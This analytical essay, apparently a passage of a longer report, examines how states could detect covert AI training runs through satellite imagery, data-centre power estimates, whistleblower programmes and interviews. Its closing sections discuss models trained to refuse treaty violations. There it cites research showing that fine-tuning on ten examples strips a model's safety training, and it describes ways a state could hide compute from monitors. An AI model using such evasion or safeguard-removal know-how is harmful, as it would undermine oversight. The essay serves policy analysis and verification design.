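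A government can also plan its work to avoid being seen. Before its nuclear tests in 1998, India did much of the preparation at night and put equipment back by morning, and American spy satellites failed to give warning. Commercial satellites are easier to avoid because anyone can look up their orbits. Another approach is to mislead the public. Inkstick's *Arms Control in Today's Disinformation Environment, Part III* describes the covert Cold War campaign against the American neutron bomb, which used media outlets and front organisations. It argues that only great powers could once run operations on that scale, but digital tools now let many others do so.

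Using public sources may not protect people in closed states. Igor Sutyagin, an arms researcher in Moscow, said that everything he had given a British company came from newspapers and other published sources. A Russian court convicted him of treason in 2004 and sentenced him to fifteen years in prison. He was freed in a prisoner exchange in 2010. A Russian volunteer who photographed a missile base for foreigners would have a weaker defence than he did.

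### Finding and measuring data centres

Large data centres are easier to observe than most weapons factories because they need so much electricity and give off so much heat. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a database of them, and its *Methodology* explains that the search usually begins with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

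A data centre can look like a warehouse from above. Epoch AI tells the two apart by the cooling equipment on or around the building, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation nearby. Permits add more detail, because diesel generators pollute the air and American companies normally need a permit that lists how many they will install and how powerful each one is.

The electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat, so the cooling equipment gives an idea of how much power the computers can use:

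$$\text{computer power} = \frac{\text{number of cooling units} \times \text{capacity of each}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

A data centre's cooling system must remove heat from lighting and power supplies as well as from the computers. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its size and its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gave the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 MW.

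Other estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI could compare the cooling model's estimate with another figure, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so this range may overstate its accuracy. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

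Analysts learned a lot about a data centre in China without consulting permits, but they also had to assume a lot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the site, in Inner Mongolia, through a series of satellite images. In March 2026 the images showed water vapour above the cooling towers of one building but not above those of a second, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building had cars parked outside and coloured streaks on its cooling fans. Such streaks suggest that a fan is turning, because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating. By August it estimated that the whole site could supply 170 MW to its computers and had the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison.

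The chip figure is less certain than the power figure. Epoch AI inferred which Huawei chips were inside partly from which ones were available at the time. It also assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. If the true rate were 50%, the estimate would be about 52% too high.

The database's coverage is also limited. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that it had 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. A December estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites were in China. Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing its sites with estimated chip sales, so the figure does not measure how well it would find a site that someone was trying to hide. Most of the sites it tracks belong to companies that had announced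 them or applied for permits.

Images are more reliable for checking a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August, although the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

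The same report describes a breach of the rules at Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, but according to the report, the permits covered only 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outsiders could establish this violation because the turbines were large, outdoors and easy to count.

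### What the building does not reveal

A training run can also fit in a fairly small building. The table uses the same chips as the earlier example, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. It assumes that each chip draws 700 watts and multiplies that by 1.74, Epoch AI's factor for servers and other equipment.

| Operations in the run | Chips | Time needed | Power for the computers |
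|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 10,000 | 29 days | 12 MW |
| $10^{26}$ | 10,000 | 289 days | 12 MW |
| $10^{26}$ | 100,000 | 29 days | 122 MW |
| $10^{27}$ | 100,000 | 289 days | 122 MW |

Epoch AI says it may miss many sites below 100 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller data centres can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. A run on 10,000 chips could use one of these smaller centres. Some Amazon buildings that hold tens of thousands of AI chips have no obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. A run on 100,000 chips would be much harder to hide in a new building.

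But their organisers might not need a new building. A run that used 12 MW at a site like Horinger would use about 7% of the site's estimated power, well within the error of the estimate. Epoch AI often does not know who is using a data centre, because AI companies rent computing capacity from the owners under secret contracts. Satellites that detect heat may help show whether a building is busy. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. But chips training a forbidden model give off the same kind of heat as chips answering customers' questions with a permitted one.

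## What proposals for AI agreements take from the idea

Satellite images cannot show what a data centre's chips are computing, so researchers who study how states could verify AI agreements also want information from people. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. One is whistleblowers, a term that covers employees, contractors and even local residents who notice something suspicious.

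They do not seem to have taken the idea from the 1950s. Their references include a 1946 American report on the control of atomic energy but nothing by Melman, Bohn or Rotblat. Their precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three people revealed that the brokerage Merrill Lynch had been misusing up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The firm settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million.

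Four later works develop the idea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon states could have each of many possible checks working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet had formal peer review, gives the most detailed account of how an employee might talk to inspectors safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban some kinds of AI research, as well as training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help states check compliance with such a research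 ban.

These five works are not independent of one another. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is the lead author of three, and Peter Barnett worked on two. Wasil and colleagues also credit Mauricio Baker with the suggestion that inspectors should meet employees regularly. Any agreement among the papers may come from one small group exchanging ideas.

### Why checks on chips are not enough

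Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification and think each could eventually verify compliance by itself. One relies on security features inside AI chips, another on devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and another on sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, whereas the technical layers need much more research, and until it is done a determined government could probably get round them.

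People may also know about hardware that inspectors have not found, because somebody has to buy the chips, install them and run the experiments. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 H100s may be quite difficult. Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing to develop. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size.

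Attempts to avoid detection can create more witnesses. Baker and colleagues imagine a government that builds a data centre under water to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience of such work, so the government might have to hire one and trust its staff. Tampering with the technical checks has the same drawback. An expert in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing the design of an existing chip normally leaves a paper trail and needs several people's approval.

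Scher and Thiergart add that human sources are more flexible than devices. A device can usually check only a narrow claim, such as how many operations a chip performed, while an employee may know whether a company is keeping a loosely worded safety promise.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent, which is doubtful for the human ones. Suppose that whistleblower programmes and interviews would each miss half of all violations. If they failed independently, a quarter of violations would escape both, but if the same loyalty kept people silent in both settings, nearly half would. The overlap is partial, because a skilled interviewer may catch a loyal employee in a contradiction, and intelligence agencies can intercept messages without anyone's consent. Still, three human layers give a state less protection than three independent layers would.

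### What each proposal offers

| | Who would speak | To whom | Protection and reward | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Employees, contractors, local residents | Governments or a verifying authority | Anonymous channels, legal support, job protection, payment for verified information | Choice |
| Scher and Thiergart | People working on AI projects | International authorities | Asylum, channels that resist state surveillance, interviews in neutral places | Choice |
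| Baker and colleagues | Staff of AI developers and their suppliers | The other side's inspectors | Private visits by all relevant staff, payment for confirmed reports, asylum | Choice, but employers must send staff on the visits |
| Scher and colleagues | Researchers in or near the banned fields | American and Chinese interviewers | Asylum and payment | Choice to volunteer information; the treaty provides for interviews |
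| Scher | Anyone who knows of a secret project | The verification authority | Anonymous channels, payment, asylum for the whole family | Choice, but some staff must sign statements of compliance |

Proposals differ on whether to treat whistleblowing as something one state does alone or something both sides agree to. Wasil and colleagues class it with satellites, as a method a state can use without the other side's permission. On that view, an engineer reports directly to a foreign government and is hard to distinguish from a spy. Baker and colleagues prefer a programme agreed by both sides. They think governments may accept it as legitimate and may therefore let their citizens speak to inspectors in private, which they would never do for espionage.

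### An office that everyone visits

Encrypted messaging does not protect someone whose computer the government has broken into, or who is sitting in front of a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore want conversations to take place in person. The inspectors would control a building near the company's offices, and the company would have to send its relevant employees there from time to time. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, the police could not identify informants by watching who went in or how long they stayed. The proposal combines Szilard's office for informants with Bowen's regular interviews, so going to the office would no longer attract suspicion.

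Once inside, the employee would help check what the company had told the inspectors. The company would load its declarations, including its training code and a record of how it divided its computing power among projects, onto a computer. The employee would read the parts related to their work while a representative of each side supervised without seeing the screen. The inspectors could take away only a hash, a short code calculated from the files. If the company had shown them different files elsewhere, the codes would not match.

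This is a clear improvement on Melman's lists of warning signs, because the employee doesn't need to recognise a violation. An engineer might know only that her team used 4,000 chips in March. If the declared number is 2,000, the discrepancy is worth investigating, even if she doesn't know what the other chips were for. Compartmentation would therefore protect a government less than it did in the Manhattan Project. But Baker and colleagues accept that a government might divide the work so carefully, and choose such loyal staff, that everyone who knew enough to expose it would lie.

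The company could also cheat by leaving out the people who know most, or by sending impostors. Inspectors could compare the list of visitors with published research and social media, and ask each visitor questions that anyone in the job they claim to have should be able to answer. Each impostor would also be another person who could reveal the deception. Sending everyone is impractical for the largest suppliers. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and Amazon's cloud computing business each have around 100,000 employees, so they would send only the most relevant.

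Governments and companies would still worry about their secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree in advance on what employees may disclose. An employee could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. This is much narrower than the Clark–Sohn clause, which covered "any" information about a violation, so governments would find it easier to accept an exemption from secrecy laws.

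The two sides would also agree on the questions inspectors could ask, so that a company could learn from its employees whether an inspector had pressed them for trade secrets. Unfortunately, this would give the company a respectable reason to question employees after every visit.

### Interviews and lie detectors

Article IX of the draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work in the banned fields or now work in neighbouring ones. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Scher repeats this suggestion, but Scher and Thiergart wanted interviews held in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety.

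The Iraqi scientists' fear of speaking freely is a strong reason to interview researchers in private. An official's presence does the most harm when the official's own government is under suspicion. A lawyer from a third country could protect a researcher from bullying without reporting back to the researcher's government.

The number of interviews looks manageable if the inspectors concentrate on the leading companies, which Scher and colleagues estimate employ about 5,000 technical staff. If each interviewer sees two people a day for 200 days a year, 13 interviewers could see all 5,000 annually. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and interviewing all of them each year would take 175 interviewers. They also estimate that companies making the relevant hardware employ around a million people, who would require 2,500 interviewers.

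Article IX would also provide for tracking where these researchers work and placing auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden research. Rotblat proposed a similar register of nuclear experts that would show who had changed jobs. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a ban might need similar help.

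Scher would also fund research into lie detection and use it on researchers and officials likely to know about secret projects. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but he acknowledges that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 researchers are working on a secret project, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 16% of everyone else. It would flag eight guilty people and about 1,600 innocent ones. Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but in this example inspectors would have to investigate about 200 people for each one they caught. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

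### What survives from the 1950s

Proposals for AI agreements keep many of the old incentives for informants. Scher, like Clark and Sohn, wants asylum for the informant's whole family. Szilard's million-dollar reward has become a percentage, modeled on the SEC's payments to whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues would discourage false reports by paying only for reports that someone else can confirm, which is safer than Szilard's plan to pay first and ask for the money back.

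An AI inspectorate could not fund rewards the way the SEC does, however, because the SEC pays informants from the penalties it collects from offenders. The inspectorate could not count on collecting fines from the United States or China, so it would need another source of money. If the American government paid a Chinese engineer and offered her a new home, China would probably regard her as a spy, whatever her status under the treaty. An international fund that every party contributed to would look less like bribery.

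The AI proposals give the general public almost no role. Apart from the local residents in the 2024 list, the people they would rely on for reports mostly work in AI, in government or for suppliers. Nobody proposes guaranteed airtime or a radio in every home. Instead, Scher would make sure that the researchers closest to the banned work knew the rules and how to report a violation. This makes sense, since a passer-by is unlikely to recognise a training run.

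The draft treaty also drops the universal duty to report. Article IX requires each government to punish people who do forbidden research and to set up a secure way of reporting accidental discoveries, but it sets no penalty for failing to report. The penalty itself would have made little difference. Without the duty, however, informants charged with treason can't argue that the law required them to report, and asylum protects only those who manage to leave the country.

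One of Scher's measures would restore some of what the duty was meant to achieve. World leaders would publicly declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders, and encourage people to report it. Bohn wanted governments to publicise the law for much the same reason.

Scher's precedent is a 1973 order from CIA director James Schlesinger that all employees report activities outside the agency's legal charter. The order produced nearly 700 pages on assassination plots, illegal surveillance and other abuses. But an order to report can work well inside an organisation without informing outsiders. These reports went to the director, and the public learned about the CIA's domestic spying from a newspaper in December 1974.

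Scher's other measure would require at least five employees from different parts of a company to periodically sign a statement that the company was doing no forbidden research and planned none. Bohn wanted to punish people for silence, which is easy to excuse, but some people who would keep a secret might refuse to lie in a signed statement. Scher expects the measure to fail against a highly competent adversary, and a company could easily choose signatories who knew nothing about any forbidden research.

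A newer suggestion would apply the duty to AI systems. As these systems take over more AI research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer will be able to expose it. Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could require developers to train engineering AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Developers could omit or undo this training, but the people who did so would then know about the violation. Scher and Thiergart discuss the more modest aim of building models that will not help anyone break a treaty, which they estimate would take "1–100? years".

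### Whistleblower laws in late 2026

Existing laws offer little protection to someone who reports a secret training run to a foreign or international body. In the United States, a California law in force since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would protect reports to employers, federal agencies and Congress. Neither covers reports to foreign or international bodies, and the Espionage Act makes it a crime to give defence secrets to a foreign government. The European Union comes closest to protecting such reports, because its whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act to EU institutions, which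 are international bodies for a French or German engineer, as well as to national authorities. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, so neither would probably cover a government's secret project. China's Cybersecurity Law allows anyone to report violations to the Chinese authorities, who must keep the informant's identity confidential, but Article 111 of its Criminal Law punishes people who unlawfully supply state secrets or intelligence to organisations abroad.

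### How feasible is "high feasibility"?

Scher and Thiergart give both whistleblower programmes and interviews their top rating, "High", which means that they know of no major technological obstacle. They estimate that states could design and introduce both in less than a year, assuming political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

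On those terms, the rating is reasonable for a basic programme, since governments know how to rent an office, hire interviewers and publish a telephone number. But Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious programme, with asylum guarantees and channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. The best available design for such a channel is probably the building that everyone visits, which works only if the government under inspection keeps sending people there. Several countries would also have to change their secrecy laws, or at least promise not to use them against informants.

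The assumption about political will is harder to accept. Scher and Thiergart expect the main threat to come from well-resourced states trying to evade the agreement. Leaders are unlikely to order a secret training run if they are as determined to prevent an AI disaster as the American government was to prevent another terrorist attack. The assumption may hold when a government signs the agreement but fail several years later, when the government decides to cheat. Compulsory visits would help then, because a government that stopped them would be openly breaking the agreement.

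The other ratings also depend mainly on how easy a programme is to set up. Wasil and colleagues say that whistleblowing needs little further research because governments have used it before. Baker and colleagues call it "implementation-ready" but say its effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Scher, who is more confident, considers whistleblowers and interviews straightforward to introduce and thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. He bases his rankings on an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

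The SEC's record partly supports that confidence. According to Baker and colleagues, it awarded informants about $600 million in 2023. Since an award cannot exceed 30% of the penalty, those informants must have contributed to at least $2 billion in penalties. Evidently, many people will report wrongdoing when the reward is large and the government is on their side. The SEC's record does not cover the case of an engineer who exposes a state's own training run, because that engineer would have the government as an opponent.

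Iraq is a closer precedent for interviews. The inspectors there had the right from the start to question people in private, but they took three months to hold the first such interview with a weapons scientist.

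## Testing the idea on a covert training run

Ten thousand AI chips could complete a training run at the EU's threshold in about a third of the time it took inspectors in Iraq to secure a private interview with one weapons scientist, although planning and experiments beforehand would take longer. An inspectorate that relied on insiders would therefore need insiders to recognise the violation and at least one of them to report it early.

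### Who would know

| | What they would see | Could they recognise a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers and shippers | Orders, delivery addresses and returned faulty parts | Only if they knew that the buyer or address was undeclared |
| Builders | Unusually heavy cooling and electrical equipment | They could recognise a data centre, but not its purpose |
| Power and network staff | A large, steady demand for electricity and heavy data traffic | Much the same as the builders |
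| Data-centre operators | Which team is using the chips and for how long | Often, if they knew what the company had declared |
| Researchers | The size of the model, its training data and its test results | Most could, unless they worked on a small part of it |
| Officials | The orders, the budget and the cover story | Yes |

Builders and electricians could report an undeclared data centre. If the run took place at a declared one, they would have nothing to report, because a forbidden run uses the same chips and software as a permitted one. Under the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations, a run on 2,000 chips of the kind used in the earlier examples would become illegal on its fifteenth day, but a technician working there would notice no change.

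Researchers would know more, but some might believe the run was legal. A manager could tell them that the government had declared it to the inspectorate. They could check this only if the inspectorate showed them the declaration, as Baker and colleagues propose.

### Staff and time

Published estimates mostly cover how many people could do this kind of research, not how many a secret project would employ. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. The author lists of technical reports give a better idea of the staff for one model. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 people, and Meta's report on Llama 3 lists more than 500. These lists leave out builders and electricians but include people who worked on only one small part.

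DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months. The run took roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which would violate the draft treaty but is below the EU's threshold. The two months exclude the earlier research, which other people might also have known about.

A covert training run might need only a small team once it was under way, because long runs need little attention from their operators. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, most of them caused by hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

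### How many chips could a government hide?

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. It estimates that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain no more than about a million chips, and no single government is likely to hold all of them. The paper concludes that hiding a site with the power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult, but that nobody could completely rule one out. It recommends whistleblower programmes as an additional check.

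The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China. The group thinks investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to the essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99% of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

The missing 1% or so could still be a lot of chips. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that if China began a year before the agreement, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone would find them later. At the rate used earlier, 1.5 million H100s would draw about 1,800 megawatts, more than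 ten times Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei site at Horinger. Newer chips would need less power, but a government would still have to spread them over many sites and employ people at each one.

In response to the objection that countries would cheat, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, argues that audits of chip suppliers, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers would together make large covert projects hard to hide. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* goes further and concludes that its combination of methods makes such an operation "highly unlikely" to stay secret.

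"Highly unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. The percentages from Plan A are more precise, but they measure the share of chips investigators could find. Investigators who found 99% of a country's chips might still miss a covert run every time, because its organisers would use the other 1%. None of these estimates separates the contribution of insiders from that of satellites or audits.

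### Four cases

The earlier formula, $P = 1-e^{-nrT}$, can give a rough idea of what insiders would add, where $T$ is the time until the model or research is finished. The headcounts and times below are guesses based on the projects described above.

The rates are hardest to choose. For a company in an open country, the lower rate is Grimes's estimate for the FBI laboratory, about 2.5 in 10,000. The upper rate, 1 in 100, is based on the 2024 open letter. Eleven of its thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, which then had more than a thousand employees, so at most about 1% were willing to criticise it in this way. Exposing a secret is harder than signing a letter, but under a treaty the informant could expect a reward and legal protection.

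Two secret weapons programmes give a guide to how often insiders inform on a state project. If Biopreparat had 5,000 staff for the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, it produced one informant in 75,000 person-years. At Dimona, about 150 people could enter the underground building, and roughly 20 years passed before Vanunu spoke, so the rate was one informant in 3,000 person-years. Each rate rests on a single person. The true rate for state projects could be lower than either, because both come from programmes that somebody exposed.

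| Case | People who know | Yearly rate per person | Time | Chance of a report: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company in an open country | 200–1,000 | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100 | 6–18 months | 2.5% | 46% | over 99.9% |
| A state project in a closed country | 200–2,000 | 1 in 75,000 to 1 in 3,000 | 1–3 years | 0.3% | 7% | 86% |
| A run on chips hidden before the agreement | 50–500 | 1 in 75,000 to 1 in 3,000 | 1–10 years | 0.07% | 3% | 81% |
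| A small group with little compute | 3–20 | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100 | 1–5 years | 0.07% | 3% | 63% |

The low column uses the smallest value of each quantity, and the high column uses the largest. The middle column uses the geometric mean of each range, so its $nrT$ is above the low value by the same factor as it is below the high value. It is a convenient reference point, but there is no evidence that it is the most likely result.

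The ranges are too wide to settle whether insiders would expose a particular run. But they do show that the idea has the best chance against a company hiding a run from its own government, because hundreds of employees could report it to people who would protect them. A state that orders the run itself has far less to fear from insiders.

For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) says the IAEA's modelling standards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. For a state project that 1,000 people knew about for two years to have a 90% chance of being reported, each person would need about a 1 in 870 chance of reporting it each year. That rate is seventeen times the middle rate in the table.

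The third case assumes that a government hides about ten thousand chips. Hiding the 1.5 million in the Plan A estimate would involve many more people, and they might have to keep the secret longer. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's calculation that a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If 2,000 people knew for ten years, the chance of a report would be 74% at the middle rate of 1 in 15,000. Insiders are therefore much more likely to expose a long race for superintelligence than a single forbidden run.

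The small group is hard to catch because many of the innovations that Barnett studied needed only a few chips. But Scher points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and that some of the most important ones show their value only at larger scale. A group that wanted to turn a discovery into a powerful model would eventually need many more chips, and probably more people. Scher suggests that inspectors check the code of large runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, which might expose the earlier research even if nobody in the group had talked.

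### Whether a report would come in time

At the middle values, the company would finish in about ten months, while the first report would take 17 months to arrive on average. The state project would finish its model in 21 months, while the first report would take 24 years on average. The chances in the table are not zero because a report could arrive much earlier than the average.

The inspectorate would then have to confirm the report. One participant in *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs, the model's outputs or many internal messages. Collecting these takes time and increases the risk of getting caught. Baker and colleagues would also forbid employees to hand over models, data or code, so a whistleblower might instead have to give enough detail for inspectors to find the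 evidence themselves.

If confirmation takes three months, the chance that it comes before the model is finished falls from 46% to 35% for the company, and from 7% to 6% for the state project. Fifteen months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the first foreign visit to Soviet biological sites. With a delay that long, the company would always finish its model before confirmation came, and the state project's chance of being caught in time would be 2%.

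A late report is a bigger problem for AI than for missiles. Inspectors who find an illegal missile can watch its owner destroy it, but a model is a computer file, and inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. Late discovery would still be useful, because the owner needs many chips to run a large model for many users, and inspectors could try to locate or disable those chips.

A government could use fewer chips so that it can hide a smaller site from satellites, but this may increase its risk of being caught because the training run would take longer. If the same 200 people oversee a run that takes ten months instead of one, they have ten times as long to report it before it ends.

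### A few worried people

An average rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose a state project has 500 staff, and 495 of them each have a 1 in 15,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. The other five are frightened of what they are building, and each has a 1 in 10 chance. Those five alone create a 41% chance of at least one report within a year. If the organisers replace them with people like the others, the chance of a report from the whole project is only about 3%.

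Many AI researchers have such fears. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. A government could probably screen out the most outspoken, but someone might become frightened during the project, after seeing what the model could do. Alibek and Mirzayanov both turned against programmes that had trusted them with senior or sensitive jobs.

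Colleagues outside the project may notice who has disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that research on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and that leading scientists in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Frontier AI research is also a small field, and if fifty well-known engineers left their companies in the same month, their friends would talk about it.

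A researcher's silence would be a less useful clue now because leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret. A ban on frontier research would also push thousands of people into other jobs, so most of those who stopped publishing would have an innocent explanation. Inspectors would need to know where people had gone, which is a reason to track researchers, as the draft treaty would. With that information, inspectors could use silence to help choose whom to interview.

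AI companies also leak. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay by a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that outsiders could pick up important research secrets at parties in San Francisco. In 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report that found neither AI companies nor their data centres could stop a capable state from stealing their models.

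Most of this information reaches friends, journalists, rivals or spies, and an inspectorate would hear of it only by chance. People also gossip more freely about a new training method than about a crime. Still, the leaks make an existing company less likely to succeed in hiding a run just by telling its employees not to mention it. A state that wanted to hide one would do better to move the work elsewhere, with new staff and stricter rules.

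It could also stop them from leaving. In March 2025 *The Information* reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. The reported aim was to protect commercial and state secrets. Pasechnik and Kamel spoke only after getting abroad, so a similar restriction would make a covert run much safer for its organisers. Baker and colleagues' building near the office would help employees who could not travel, as long as the government kept sending them there.

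### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do some of the work that a secret project would otherwise need people to do. In *When AI Builds Itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it added to its products and research systems in May. In September it said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

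OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

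An outside test was less encouraging for the companies. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

None of these figures shows how many employees a secret project could do without. A researcher who writes less code may use the time to run more experiments, and a company may keep everyone it has. Even if the number of informed people fell by the same 26%, the middle estimate for the state project would drop only from 7% to about 5%. If automation removed nine in ten of these people, the estimate would drop to 0.7%, and those who remained would probably be the ones the government trusted most.

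Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, a project will mainly need chips. He therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a ban on research. He also notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, though inspectors could monitor them closely and face fewer legal and moral objections.

Some people would still know about the training run, because somebody has to obtain the chips, keep the site running and decide what the model is for. These jobs involve fewer people than research does, and many of those people would see only what the builders and technicians in the earlier table would see. Insiders would therefore have a better chance of noticing and reporting a violation under an agreement reached before companies automate most of their research than under one reached afterwards, unless the later agreement also kept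 highly capable research models away from secret projects.

### Models that refuse or report

Scher and Thiergart think it is probably feasible to make current models refuse to violate international agreements, given a few years of research and substantial effort. They warn that this may be extremely difficult with more capable models, for the same reasons that it is hard to make such models reliably follow any set of human values.

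A model also has to recognise the violation. Like a technician in the data centre, it may see only an ordinary task, such as fixing an error in a training program, and be unable to tell whether the run is legal. An agreement could require the model to ask for a digital certificate showing that inspectors had registered the run. The model could then refuse to help without one, but it would still have to recognise that it was working on a large run.

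A government with its own copy of a model can train it further, which can remove refusals quite easily. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Companies have worked on better safeguards since then, but Scher still sees significant problems in making refusal training robust. He suggests keeping highly capable research models from spreading, since a government cannot alter a model it does not have. He also warns that companies' security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state from stealing one.

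Even an imperfect refusal could help. If organisers had to write the code themselves, they would need more engineers, and each of those engineers might talk.

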